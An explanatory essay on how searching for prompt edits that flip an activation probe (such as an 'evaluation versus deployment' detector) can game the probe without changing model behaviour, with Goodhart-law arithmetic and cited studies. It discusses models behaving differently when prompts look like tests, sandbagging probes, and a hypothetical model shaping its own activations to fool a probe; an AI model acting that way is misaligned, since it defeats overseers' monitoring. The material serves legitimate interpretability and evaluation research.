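# Gaming a probe with input edits: when a classifier's verdict flips and the model's behaviour does not follow

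## Probes, edits and the two ways a flip can mislead

Researchers who want to know which features of a prompt drive a large language model's behaviour can study the numbers the model computes internally as well as the text it produces. One common tool is the probe, a small classifier that takes those internal numbers as input and estimates whether some concept is present, for example whether the prompt looks like a test. Some researchers rewrite a prompt in several ways, keep the version that changes the probe's output most, and check whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Searching with a probe takes little compute, but it can easily turn up edits that change the probe's output and little else.

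### How a probe works

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer of the network updates these vectors. Their values at a given layer are the model's activations, and in a fairly small model such as Llama-2-7B each token's vector has 4,096 entries. A linear probe takes one such vector, h, and computes

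score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The vector w holds one weight for each entry of h, w·h is the sum of each entry times its weight, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The score exceeds 0.5 exactly when w·h + b is positive, so a flat boundary divides the space of possible activations in two.

To train a probe, a researcher collects texts with and without the concept, runs them through the model, whose own weights stay fixed, and records the activations at one layer. The researcher then chooses w and b so that the scores match the labels. The usual method is logistic regression, which minimises

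−Σ [y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)] + λ‖w‖²,

where y is 1 for a text with the concept and 0 for one without, s is the probe's score, and λ sets a penalty on large weights. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe of this type on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Questions from standard benchmarks supplied the "evaluation" examples, and 1,076 messages from chatbot users, matched to the benchmark questions in length, supplied the "deployment" ones.

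A prompt has many tokens, each with its own vector, so the researcher also has to decide how to reduce the vectors to one score. Devbunova used only the last token. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared that choice with averages and maxima over the whole text. They found that the last token did consistently worse for their concept, which was whether a conversation could lead to significant harm. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, used neither logistic regression nor a sigmoid. They subtracted the average activation in deployment contexts from the average in test contexts and used the difference as w. A prompt's score is the average of w·h over its tokens. Leaving out the sigmoid doesn't change how a single vector is classified, because the sigmoid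 preserves order and any cut-off on one scale has an equivalent on the other.

That cut-off is the decision threshold, which need not be 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues chose theirs to maximise the sum of the probe's accuracy on test prompts and its accuracy on deployment prompts. A probe flip occurs when an edit to the text moves the score across the threshold, regardless of how the model responds. In an invented example with three-entry activations, let w = (2, −1, 0.5), b = −0.5 and the threshold be 0.5. A prompt with h = (0.2, 0.6, 0.4) gives w·h + b = −0.5 and a score of 0.38. An edit that changes the activations to (0.6, 0.3, 0.4) raises the sum to 0.6 and the score to 0.65, so the probe flips.

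Alain and Bengio introduced the linear probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) as a way to see what information each layer of a network makes available, and they found that classes became easier to separate at deeper layers. Belinkov wrote in *Probing Classifiers* (2021) that one of the main criticisms of probing is that it is correlational. An accurate probe shows that the concept can be recovered from the activations, but not that the model uses it to produce its output.

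In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted linear probes to predict the birth years of named people from Llama-2-7B's activations. These probes predict a number instead of a class, but the principle is the same. The probe without a penalty on its weights had the lowest prediction error of the methods they compared, on the data used to fit it. They then took the activations for one person and replaced the component along this probe's direction with the value from a second person. If the model used that direction, its guess at the birth decade should have moved towards the second person's. The error relative to the second person's decade was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A probe with a strong penalty predicted birth years less accurately but reduced this error to 7.1, so choosing by prediction accuracy alone would have favoured the probe whose direction had less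 influence on the model's guess.

### Searching for edits with a probe

Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of search in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* to make test-like prompts look more like ordinary use. They started with 371 role-playing scenarios and had a language model write seven versions of each, with instructions to preserve the meaning. They scored every rewrite with one of the probes from Nguyen and colleagues, oriented so that a higher score meant "more like deployment". For each scenario, they kept the highest-scoring rewrite, or the original if no rewrite scored above it.

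A researcher who has done this can report the probe-flip rate, which is the share of inputs whose selected edit moves the probe's score across the threshold. The rate covers only the edits selected using the probe's own scores. It excludes the six other rewrites of each prompt and everything the model wrote.

The main reason to judge edits with a probe is that measuring behaviour directly takes many responses per edit. Behaviour varies from one response to the next, so one has to estimate a behaviour rate, which is how often the model shows the behaviour over repeated responses to the same input. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, sample 30 responses per prompt. In one of their examples, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min"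 to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30. Even with 30 responses, the standard error is about 9 percentage points when the true rate is 50%.

Applying that sampling effort to the search above gives a hypothetical bill:

| What the researcher measures | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Probe score of every rewrite | 371 × 7 | 2,597 readings |
| Behaviour rate of every rewrite | 371 × 7 × 30 | 77,910 responses |
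| Behaviour rate of the original and the selected rewrite only | 371 × 2 × 30 | 22,260 responses |

The true difference is larger than the factor of 30 between the first two rows. A probe reading takes one pass of the prompt through the model and a sum of products. A response takes a further pass for each token the model writes, often several hundred, and then a person or another model has to judge the result. McKenzie and colleagues report that probes use six orders of magnitude less compute, but they compare probes with separate language models that monitor a conversation, and they assume the monitored model has already computed the activations. A search over edits needs a fresh pass for every rewrite, so the reduction is smaller, though still large enough to explain why people search this way.

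As the last row of the table shows, someone who searches with the probe can still check behaviour afterwards on the selected edits alone, which takes less than a third of the work of measuring it on every candidate edit. Problems arise when they rely on the flip rate instead of that check.

In this role the probe score is a proxy, an easily obtained measure used in place of the quantity one cares about. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. Parker, Parsons and Azevedo's *Goodhart’s Law* quotes the popular version, from Strathern in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a definition closer to the present case, in which a Goodhart effect occurs when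 optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. Probe scores and behaviour may correlate well across unselected prompts. Once a researcher keeps only the highest scorer of several, that relationship no longer has to hold among the remaining prompts, in part because the highest of several scores tends to contain a favourable error. This can happen without anyone intending it, since choosing among seven candidates per prompt is already a form of optimisation.

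Researchers can also optimise a model's activations or weights against a probe, but the subject here is mainly the input. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) and *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) both optimise the weights.

### Two failures

Suppose an edit flips a probe for "this prompt looks like a test", and a researcher concludes that the model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test. That conclusion requires both that the edit changed the concept and that this change altered the behaviour, but the flip alone doesn't establish either.

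In the first failure, the probe flips but the behaviour does not change. Experiments that edit activations directly show that this is possible in principle. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes a test of probes for four concepts on the small model Llama-3.2-1B. Removing internal features that contributed to the probe's score but not to the model's output changed the score for all but one weak probe, yet left the model's most likely next token unchanged in every case. Removing features that contributed only to the output changed that token every time and left the score roughly unchanged. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar result for behaviour. Features that only the probe relied on affected its readout and nothing else, while features that the probe and the model shared affected the output.

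An edit to the text changes activations throughout the network, so one cannot assume that it will affect only the probe. But it can flip the probe's verdict without changing the concept. When Devbunova had a language model recast ordinary user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, the probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluations. Rewriting the requests in a formal academic tone, with no change of layout, had almost no effect. The probe had learned the format of its training examples. Devbunova did not measure whether Llama also behaved differently on the recast requests, so the experiment does not show how many of the flips occurred without a change in behaviour.

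In the second failure, the behaviour does change, perhaps in the predicted direction, but because of something other than the intended concept. In a hypothetical example, an edit turns a multiple-choice question about a dangerous chemical into a casual open-ended request for the same information. The probe flips from "test" to "deployment", and the model's refusal rate rises from 20% to 70%. The model may be more careful when a prompt looks real, or it may refuse because an open-ended answer would have to spell out a procedure, whereas the original question needed only a letter. The flip and the rise in refusals are consistent with both explanations.

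*Representation Without Control* (2026) identifies this risk in a study of whether models share the human tendency to take different risks after a loss on paper than after a final one. The prompt distinguishes the two kinds of loss only through its wording, so a model that merely reacts to wording could appear to show the effect without representing the distinction.

There is also some evidence that an edit can change behaviour by a route the probe does not capture. Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding a sentence to the prompt that suggested the model was in deployment recovered 83% of the loss, while adding the probe's own direction to the activations (steering) recovered less than 5%. They tried only a few steering strengths, and the weak result could reflect a poor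 choice of strength or layer. Still, if the added sentence worked by shifting the quantity that the probe measures, steering should probably have recovered more.

Concordance is the share of probe-flipping edits that also change the model's behaviour. An edit counts as changing behaviour if it shifts the behaviour rate in the predicted direction by more than a threshold fixed in advance. The threshold is a matter of judgement. Karvonen and colleagues, for instance, accept the claim that an edit changes a behaviour if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, reject it if the rate moves by 15 or less, and exclude the cases in between.

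Concordance can detect only the first failure, because it measures whether behaviour changed when the probe flipped, not why it changed. Suppose selected edits to 100 prompts flip the probe in 40 cases, and the model's behaviour changes in 10 of those 40. The flip rate is 40% and the concordance is 25%, with no measured change in behaviour for the other 30 flips. If the model was responding to the layout of the question in 8 of the 10 cases where behaviour changed, and not to whether it looked like a test, the concordance is still 25%. If layout had changed the model's behaviour in all 40 cases, the concordance would have been 100% even though the concept played no part. To find the reason for a change, a researcher has to vary the suspected alternative on its own, for example by changing a prompt's layout while keeping it equally test-like.

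## How picking the highest-scoring edit picks the probe's errors

An edit can raise a probe's score by changing the concept, or by changing something else that the probe happens to respond to. Take the raw score, the sum w·h + b before the sigmoid, and write its change under an edit as

S = C + E.

Here C is the part of the change that comes from the concept, and E, the probe error, is the rest, such as the effect of a new layout. The researcher sees only S and keeps the edit with the largest S. Because a large sum usually has two large parts, the winning edit tends to have both a larger C and a larger E than the average edit. Manheim and Garrabrant use the same sum, with the true goal in place of C, to model the simplest Goodhart effect.

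### What each part gains

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out the split for reward models, which are networks trained to score a language model's responses as people would. If C and E are independent, normal and zero on average, their formula becomes

average C at a given S = S × Var(C) / (Var(C) + Var(E)).

Each part's share of the score gain is proportional to its variance. The size of the gain depends on how many edits are compared. The largest of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.35 for k = 7 and 2.51 for k = 100. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an upper bound of √(2 ln k) on this average for responses picked in the same way, and notes that the bound grows very slowly.

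Only error that varies between candidates affects which edit is picked. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a scorer that is off by the same amount for every candidate still ranks them correctly. A constant error in a probe still does some harm, because the decision threshold doesn't shift with the scores. If the probe scored every machine-written rewrite half a point too high because of its polish, the search would pick the same edits but report more flips.

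A measure of selection pressure follows from ranks alone. Let u be the share of all possible edits that a given edit outscores. For a randomly chosen edit, u is uniform between 0 and 1, while for the best of k it has density k·u^(k−1). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, is the average of ln(k·u^(k−1)) over the winners, which comes to

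ln k − (k − 1)/k.

The formula gives 1.09 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural) for k = 7 and 3.62 for k = 100. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound, though researchers often treat it as exact, and that the bound is close only when each particular outcome is improbable. With two equally likely outcomes, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large k becomes. So a rewriter that keeps producing the same few versions of a prompt exerts less selection pressure than the formula gives for that number of candidates. The formula also doesn't depend on the probe, so two searches at 1.09 nats can differ completely in how much of the pressure acts on the concept rather than on the probe's errors.

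### An invented search over seven edits

Suppose C and E are independent and normally distributed with mean zero across the edits a rewriter might produce, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for C and 1 for E. Every prompt starts 1.0 below the probe's threshold, so an edit flips the probe if S exceeds 1.0. The model's behaviour changes exactly when C exceeds 1.0. These figures are made up, and the last assumption favours the probe because it rules out behaviour changes unrelated to the concept.

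S then has a standard deviation of √1.25, or 1.12. A single random edit flips the probe 19% of the time and changes behaviour 2% of the time. Picking the highest-scoring of seven edits raises the probe-flip rate to 1 − 0.8145⁷, or 76%, and the rate of behaviour change to about 7%. The average gain in score is 1.12 × 1.35 = 1.51 points, with 0.30 from the concept and 1.21 from error. Error contributes 80% of the gain because it makes up 80% of the variance in S.

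Over 100 prompts, selection raises the number of flips from 19 to 76, and the number of flips with no change in behaviour from about 17 to 70. Selection helps somewhat, since behaviour changes about three times as often. Selecting by C itself, as with a perfect probe, would have changed behaviour in 15 of the 100.

Concordance hardly changes, from 7% for random edits to 8% for the best of seven. When the probe's error is normally distributed, a higher winning score is evidence of more concept change as well as more error, so searching produces many more flips without making each one less trustworthy. Low concordance among selected edits therefore doesn't by itself show that selection caused it, which is one reason to compare them with unselected edits.

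*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) proves a general version of this arithmetic. When a proxy and the true goal are jointly normal with correlation ρ, choosing the best of N by the proxy achieves a fraction ρ of the gain from choosing by the goal itself. In the example ρ is 0.45, so the search would have to try nearly 500 edits to change the concept as much as a perfect probe does with seven. The paper also derives an approximation for very large N, in which matching a perfect proxy's best of N takes N^(1/ρ²) candidates, or about 17,000 here. Reddy M and Karmakar found that this approximation overstated the number needed by 8 to 24 times at small N, while the exact calculation was within 3.4%.

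### A rare cue, and why the tail matters

Now suppose one edit in 20 has a surface cue, such as a particular layout, that raises the score by 3 points but doesn't affect the concept. Everything else stays the same.

| Edits tried per prompt | Chance that the pool contains the cue | Flip rate without / with the cue | Concordance without / with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19% / 22% | 7% / 6% |
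| 7 | 30% | 76% / 83% | 8% / 7% |
| 100 | over 99% | 100% / 100% | 17% / 7% |

In a search over seven edits, most pools don't contain the cue, so it does little damage. In a search over 100, the cue is nearly always present, and the highest-scoring edit contains it 92% of the time. The larger search would have raised concordance to 17% without the cue, because an edit needs an unusually large score to beat 99 others and some of that score comes from the concept. When the cue is present, however, the main competition is among the roughly five edits that contain it. The search therefore selects for the concept about as strongly as a search over five edits would, even though it scored 100.

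In this example, concordance would eventually recover with a still larger search, because there is only one cue and its value is fixed. With 2,000 edits, about 100 would carry the cue, and concordance would rise back to around 17%. If there were also rarer cues worth 6 points, and even rarer ones worth 12, each time the search grew it would find a new one. Error of that kind has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a very large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential, whereas a normal distribution has a light tail.

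In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider keeping only cases whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, when the error in the score is independent of the true value. They prove that as the threshold goes to infinity, the average true value of the remaining cases grows without bound if the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average returns to what it was before selection, while the proxy score keeps rising and consists almost entirely of error.

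El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, examine instead whether the proxy still correlates with the goal among the top scorers. With normally distributed error, the correlation falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. With a goal confined between 0 and 1 and exponential error, it reaches exactly zero, and further selection neither helps nor hurts. With power-law error whose tail is thicker than the goal's, it turns negative, so a higher score goes with a worse result. To get unlimited harm, they have to let the error's tail depend on the goal, so the two are no longer independent.

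Using a sigmoid to keep a probe's score between 0 and 1 doesn't remove the problem, because the same edit scores highest with or without it. Whether the errors of real probes have heavy tails is an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores one 7-billion-parameter reward model gave to 16,000 generated texts were approximately normally distributed. They take this as a sign that the errors are light-tailed too, but they think independence probably fails in practice.

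Very long tails are not needed for trouble at moderate k. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats right and wrong answers as two groups with normal scores. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones are more spread out, accuracy first improves with N and then declines. The wrong group's best score catches up at around

exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

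where μ and σ are the mean and spread of the scores of correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. The same reasoning applies to edits that do and don't change behaviour. Suppose the effective edits score 1 point higher on average, with a spread of 1 against 1.5 for the rest. The formula gives e², or about 7 edits. Reduce the larger spread to 1.25 and it gives e⁸, about 3,000. The formula is a rough approximation at small numbers, but it does show how strongly the answer depends on a quantity that researchers seldom report.

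### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart effects. A search over edits can involve all of them, often together.

The *regressional* variant occurs when selecting for a high score selects for noise along with the goal, as in the search over seven edits. It affects every inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest variant to beat, since one can use Bayes' rule to discount the score. In the example, a researcher who knew the variances would attribute a fifth of any score gain to the concept. This corrects the estimate, but the same edit still ranks first because every candidate's score is multiplied by one fifth.

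In the *extremal* variant, selection moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. A probe trained on benchmark questions and chat messages may rank those correctly, but the highest-scoring of 100 rewrites may resemble neither. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) makes the equivalent point about responses: a learned reward can be accurate on typical samples and inaccurate on the ones that best-of-N returns. High accuracy on held-out ordinary text is therefore limited evidence that the probe is accurate on selected edits. The discount for noise doesn't carry over either, because it relies on variances measured among ordinary edits.

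The *causal* variant arises from intervention. If two things go together only because they share a cause, changing one does not change the other. Exam-like formatting and being a test go together in a probe's training data because people who write tests format them that way. Adding the formatting to an ordinary request changes the probe's score but does not make the request a test. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation, and their example is a teacher who alters the grades instead of teaching. The user requests that Devbunova had recast as test questions fit this description well. One deliberate edit is enough to produce this variant, without any search. Choosing the highest-scoring of k edits then favours those the probe overrates most, as with the 3-point cue.

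The *adversarial* variant requires another agent that has its own goals and exploits the proxy because it knows someone will select on it. If the rewriter never sees a probe score and only follows an instruction to preserve meaning, nothing in the search is clearly such an agent. A rewriter that sees the scores and tries to raise them comes closer, as would a tested model that had learned to shape its own activations.

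An experiment by Reddy M and Karmakar suggests that a judge's scores are not much safer when nobody is trying to fool it. They had one language model write code and another judge it without running it. When they told a model to write subtly wrong code that would fool the judge, most of the code was right, and the judge scored it on average 0.21 below its true result on a scale from 0 to 1. They then picked the attempt that the judge overrated most from each set of 32 honest attempts, and the judge scored these on average 0.53 above their true results. They used the true results to pick these attempts, so 0.53 is larger than what selection by the judge's score alone would produce. Still, the experiment shows that a search can find overrated attempts among code that was not written to deceive.

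### Measured curves

The best evidence on how these effects grow with search comes from best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and a reward model picks one. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of human ratings by letting a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used these to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. As N grew, the gold score of the chosen response rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy's score went on rising. They described the gold score by

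R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence. They chose this form from data up to N = 1,000 and then confirmed it on a run up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The curve peaks at d = α/2β.

Independent normal noise cannot produce that peak, because with such noise the gold score always rises with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to the extremal variant and connect the noise with α. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, and more training data also reduced the damage, but the gain from data is slow. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and N up to 8,192. It found that the best achievable gold score grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well.

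A more recent curve comes from a setting closer to probes. Reddy M and Karmakar generated short programs from six arithmetic operations and defined the true reward as the fraction of eight input–output pairs that a program reproduced. Their proxy was a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, fitted to 1,000 labelled programs per task. It scored each program from counts of its operations, without running it. A single random program had an average true reward of 0.08. When they picked the best of N programs by running them, the true reward climbed steadily to 0.83 at N = 2,048. When they picked by the linear model's score, the true reward peaked near N = 512 and then fell to 0.10, even though that score kept increasing.

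That collapse did not recur when Reddy M and Karmakar repeated the experiment with about 10 billion possible programs and 120 tasks. The true reward of the linear proxy's picks reached 0.191 at N = 256 and was 0.184 at N = 4,096, a difference well within chance. A stronger proxy, built from decision trees over 359 features, was still improving at N = 4,096, though its picks earned only 59% of the reward that choosing by running the programs would have earned. They also tested language-model judges on real programming problems. On one benchmark, the weaker judge's picks earned 84% of the best available reward at N = 2 and 73% at N = 32, while the stronger judge's picks showed no significant decline.

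The effect is milder in image generation. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) used a vision-language model to pick among generated images. The judged accuracy over 398 prompts was still rising at N = 32. The one exception was a group of prompts about new objects, where accuracy peaked at N = 20 and then dropped by 0.6 percentage points. At least at these sizes, a larger search seems to be wasted more often than it does worse than a smaller one.

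Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance without a mathematical description of the gap between proxy and goal. Labelled outcomes make the problem easier. *Whether or Where?* (2026) estimates the average true value at each rank of the proxy's score and uses that curve to judge how large a search is safe within a fixed pool. Because the best of k candidates has density k·u^(k−1) at rank u, one curve predicts the result for every k. The estimate is weakest at the top ranks, however, and a large search takes nearly all its winners from there.

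### How far this carries over to probes

None of these curves comes from a search in which a probe picked edits to a prompt. The selection step and the arithmetic of ranks are the same, but the proxy relates to the goal differently, mostly to the probe's disadvantage.

The reward-model curves rise at first because a reward model is trained on judgements of what it is meant to improve, which gives its scores some real connection to the goal. A probe is trained on labels for a concept, and the researcher is still trying to find out whether that concept affects behaviour. If the model doesn't use the concept at all, a probe-guided search could find flips at every k with no initial rise in behaviour change, even if the probe detects the concept perfectly. The invented examples above excluded this possibility because they assumed that behaviour depends on C.

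Wahi describes the closest published case to an edited prompt. In a production system, an automatic procedure revised a model's instructions to raise the score given by a language-model judge. One revision raised the pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. This is a single incident, and the judge read text rather than activations.

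Choosing among only seven rewrites favours the probe, because it corresponds to about 1.1 nats, whereas the peak at N = 512 is at 5.2 and the collapse at N = 2,048 is at 6.6. If probes behaved like these reward models, a search over seven edits would still be on the rising part of the curve and should produce many more flips, a few more behaviour changes and little effect on concordance, as in the first invented example. But the position of the peak depends on the proxy, and a linear probe fitted to a few thousand texts may reach it sooner than a reward model trained on 90,000 comparisons. Instructions to preserve a prompt's meaning could also make the peak come sooner if they hold the concept nearly fixed while leaving the rewriter free to vary everything else. In the example, halving the spread of C from 0.5 to 0.25 would reduce the concept's share of the score gain from 20% to about 6%.

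## Why the probe and the model can respond differently to the same edit

In the invented searches, the probe's error was a random number and behaviour depended only on the concept. In a real model, there are specific reasons why an edit can change the probe's score without changing the behaviour.

An edit to a prompt changes the activations at some layer from h to h + Δ, and the probe's raw score changes by w·Δ, where w is the probe's weight vector. The effect on behaviour is more complicated because it depends on all the later layers, but for a small Δ it is approximately u·Δ. The vector u points in the direction in which a small change to the activations most affects a numerical measure of the behaviour, such as how strongly the model favours starting its answer with a refusal. The model's own training determines u, and nothing in the usual procedure for fitting the probe makes w similar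 to it.

The probe and the model can respond differently to the same edit if the probe relies on a surface cue that was correlated with the concept in its training data. The model may also store the concept twice, with the probe reading a copy the model doesn't use, or it may represent the concept without using it for the behaviour in question. Finally, an edit may move the activations across the probe's boundary into a region with no normal examples, where neither response is easy to predict.

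### The probe reads a surface cue

Suppose a probe responds to two properties of a prompt: whether it is a test (the concept) and whether it has the layout of one (the format). Each counts as +1 if present and −1 if absent. In this invented example, the raw score is

0.6 × concept + 0.8 × format,

and the threshold is 0. An exam question in the usual layout has both properties at +1 and scores 1.4. If a rewriter changes only the format, the score falls to 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. The probe flips, although the prompt is as much a test as it was before. If the rewriter turns the question into a genuine request but keeps the layout, the score is −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2, and the probe doesn't flip. A search for the lowest score would prefer the edit that left the concept alone to the one that changed it.

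The probe's accuracy on its training data would not reveal the problem. If every test in those data has the test layout and no other prompt does, all examples score either 1.4 or −1.4, and any two weights that add up to 1.4 would give the same scores. The penalty on large weights then determines how the 1.4 is split, with the larger share going to the property with the larger signal in the activations. With a penalty on squared weights, each property contributes to the score in proportion to the square of its signal's size, so a format signal only 15% larger than the concept signal would produce the 0.6 and 0.8 above.

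On prompts where layout and concept vary independently, this probe would be right only half the time, because its verdict always follows the format. Many papers instead report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This probe's AUROC would fall only from 1 to 0.75. Tests would score 1.4 or −0.2 and other prompts 0.2 or −1.4, which puts one pairing in four in the wrong order. A probe can therefore have an AUROC well above chance even when its flips do not reflect changes in the concept.

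*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) measured how much worse probes detect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias without textual cues. The text often revealed the behaviour, for example in the system prompt or the model's written reasoning. Filtering out those tokens cut the probes' AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting. The study also trained "model organisms", models with a deliberate flaw, which never put the behaviour into words. On these, the probes' AUROC was 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered evaluation.

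The sandbagging result, 0.51, is close to chance and worse than the two-weight example would predict. Without a format signal, the probe in that example would still score tests at 0.6 and other prompts at −0.6, and so rank them correctly. The fall to 0.51 suggests that the sandbagging probe gave the concept almost no weight, or that the concept's signal was too weak to distinguish from noise. Another possible explanation is that the specially trained models represent sandbagging in some other way.

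These results are about detection and don't include edits made to flip a probe. Their implications for edits depend on the text being removed. If the revealing sentence is an instruction to sandbag, deleting it will probably both lower the probe's score and stop the behaviour. If it is a passing remark that doesn't influence the answer, deleting it may change only the score.

*The Illusion of Intent* reports a more extreme drop for probes that detect malicious intent. Removing the most predictive words took the AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10 in several models. A probe that had only lost its information would be near 0.5, the level of chance, but these ranked harmless prompts above malicious ones in more than 90% of pairings. Something in the remaining text must have made the probes score harmless prompts higher, perhaps because the removal changed the two groups of prompts differently. The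 result is strong evidence that the probes depended on particular words, but it doesn't cleanly measure what other information they could detect.

The evaluation probes that Devbunova found to follow benchmark format are another example. But in one setting in *Telling FIBS* (2026), a probe detected sabotage more accurately than every language model that read the same steps as text.

### The smallest change that flips a probe

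A text edit changes many features of the activations at once. To study one direction at a time, researchers edit the activations directly and then run the rest of the model. They call this causal probing when they do it to test whether the model uses a concept.

The smallest activation edit that flips a linear probe is easy to derive. Let s = w·h + b be the raw score, positive before the edit, with the threshold at 0. An edit δ changes the score to s + w·δ, so to reach the boundary it must satisfy w·δ = −s. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·δ can't be larger in size than ‖w‖‖δ‖. The edit therefore needs a length of at least s/‖w‖, and this length is enough only if the edit points straight along −w:

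δ* = −(s/‖w‖²) w.

Going slightly further in the same direction flips the probe. In the linear approximation, the effect on behaviour is

u·δ* = −(s/‖w‖) ‖u‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and u. An edit of the same length along −u would have changed the behaviour by −(s/‖w‖)‖u‖. So cos θ is the fraction of the achievable effect that the probe's edit delivers. If the two directions are at right angles, the probe flips and the behaviour doesn't change at all. If the cosine is negative, the behaviour moves the opposite way.

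In the two-weight example, w = (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, so the smallest flip has length 1.4 and moves the activations from (1, 1) to (0.16, −0.12). If the model uses only the concept, the cosine is 0.6. The edit brings the probe to its boundary but leaves the concept entry positive, and it would have to be 19% longer to bring that entry to zero. Cosines can be much smaller in a real model. Two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 1/64, in which case the smallest flip would produce less than 2% of the achievable effect. The direction of Emneby and colleagues' unpenalised birth-year probe had no influence on the model's guesses, as one would expect if the cosine were near zero.

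Text edits don't follow w, so the relevant measure for them is the correlation between w·Δ and u·Δ across the edits a rewriter produces. This correlation corresponds to the ρ that limits a best-of-N search. It would equal the cosine between w and u if the edits varied equally and independently in every direction, but real rewrites are unlikely to do that.

*What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) is an early example of causal probing. It studied BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, using probes that estimate a sentence's grammatical structure. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", the missing verb is "were" if the woman saw them both falling, and "was" if the sentence has two clauses and only the dog was falling. Tucker and his co-authors adjusted BERT's activations in many small steps until the probe's output matched one of these structures,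 then ran the later layers to see which verb BERT predicted. They were looking for edits that changed both the probe's output and the model's. If an edit changed only the probe's output, they would take it as a sign that the probe and the model were misaligned.

In one study, edits to BERT's activations appeared to influence which words it filled in. In a version of BERT trained to answer questions, there was no sign that the model used sentence structure, even though probes could recover it accurately. One test question followed a sentence like "The girl saw the boy with the telescope" and asked who had the telescope, so the answer ought to depend on the structure. Either the question-answering model did not use this information, or the edits changed a part of the activations that it didn't use while the same information remained available elsewhere.

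### The model stores the concept twice

Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues (2022), in *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior*, describe how the second possibility could arise. An image classifier might have activations with 32 entries, two of which record identically whether a picture shows an animal or a vehicle. A probe can rely on either entry and be equally accurate. If the later layers use the other entry, editing the one the probe relies on won't change the model's classification. For these two entries, in the notation above, w = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1), so the cosine is zero even though both directions carry the concept perfectly.

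Their remedy was dropout, which sets a random selection of the probe's inputs to zero during training, so the probe has to learn from all the entries that carry the concept instead of relying on one. If its weights become (1, 1), the cosine with u rises from 0 to 0.71. A penalty on squared weights has a similar effect. A single weight of 1 incurs a penalty of 1, while two weights of 0.5 give the same score with a penalty of 0.5. This may partly explain why the penalised birth-year probe influenced the model's guesses when the unpenalised one didn't.

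In one study's main test, researchers edited the activations of a small image classifier so that a probe gave the correct answer to the animal-or-vehicle question. The classifier's accuracy rose from about 51% to 53% with an ordinary probe and to 54% with a dropout probe. They also used probes to tell a car at a simulated road junction about traffic it had failed to detect, and there dropout rates from 0 to 0.8 made no significant difference. The extra point in the image test could mean that the classifier stored the concept redundantly, but it could equally be because dropout reduces overfitting in general. Results from these small networks also don't establish how often language models keep duplicate copies of a concept.

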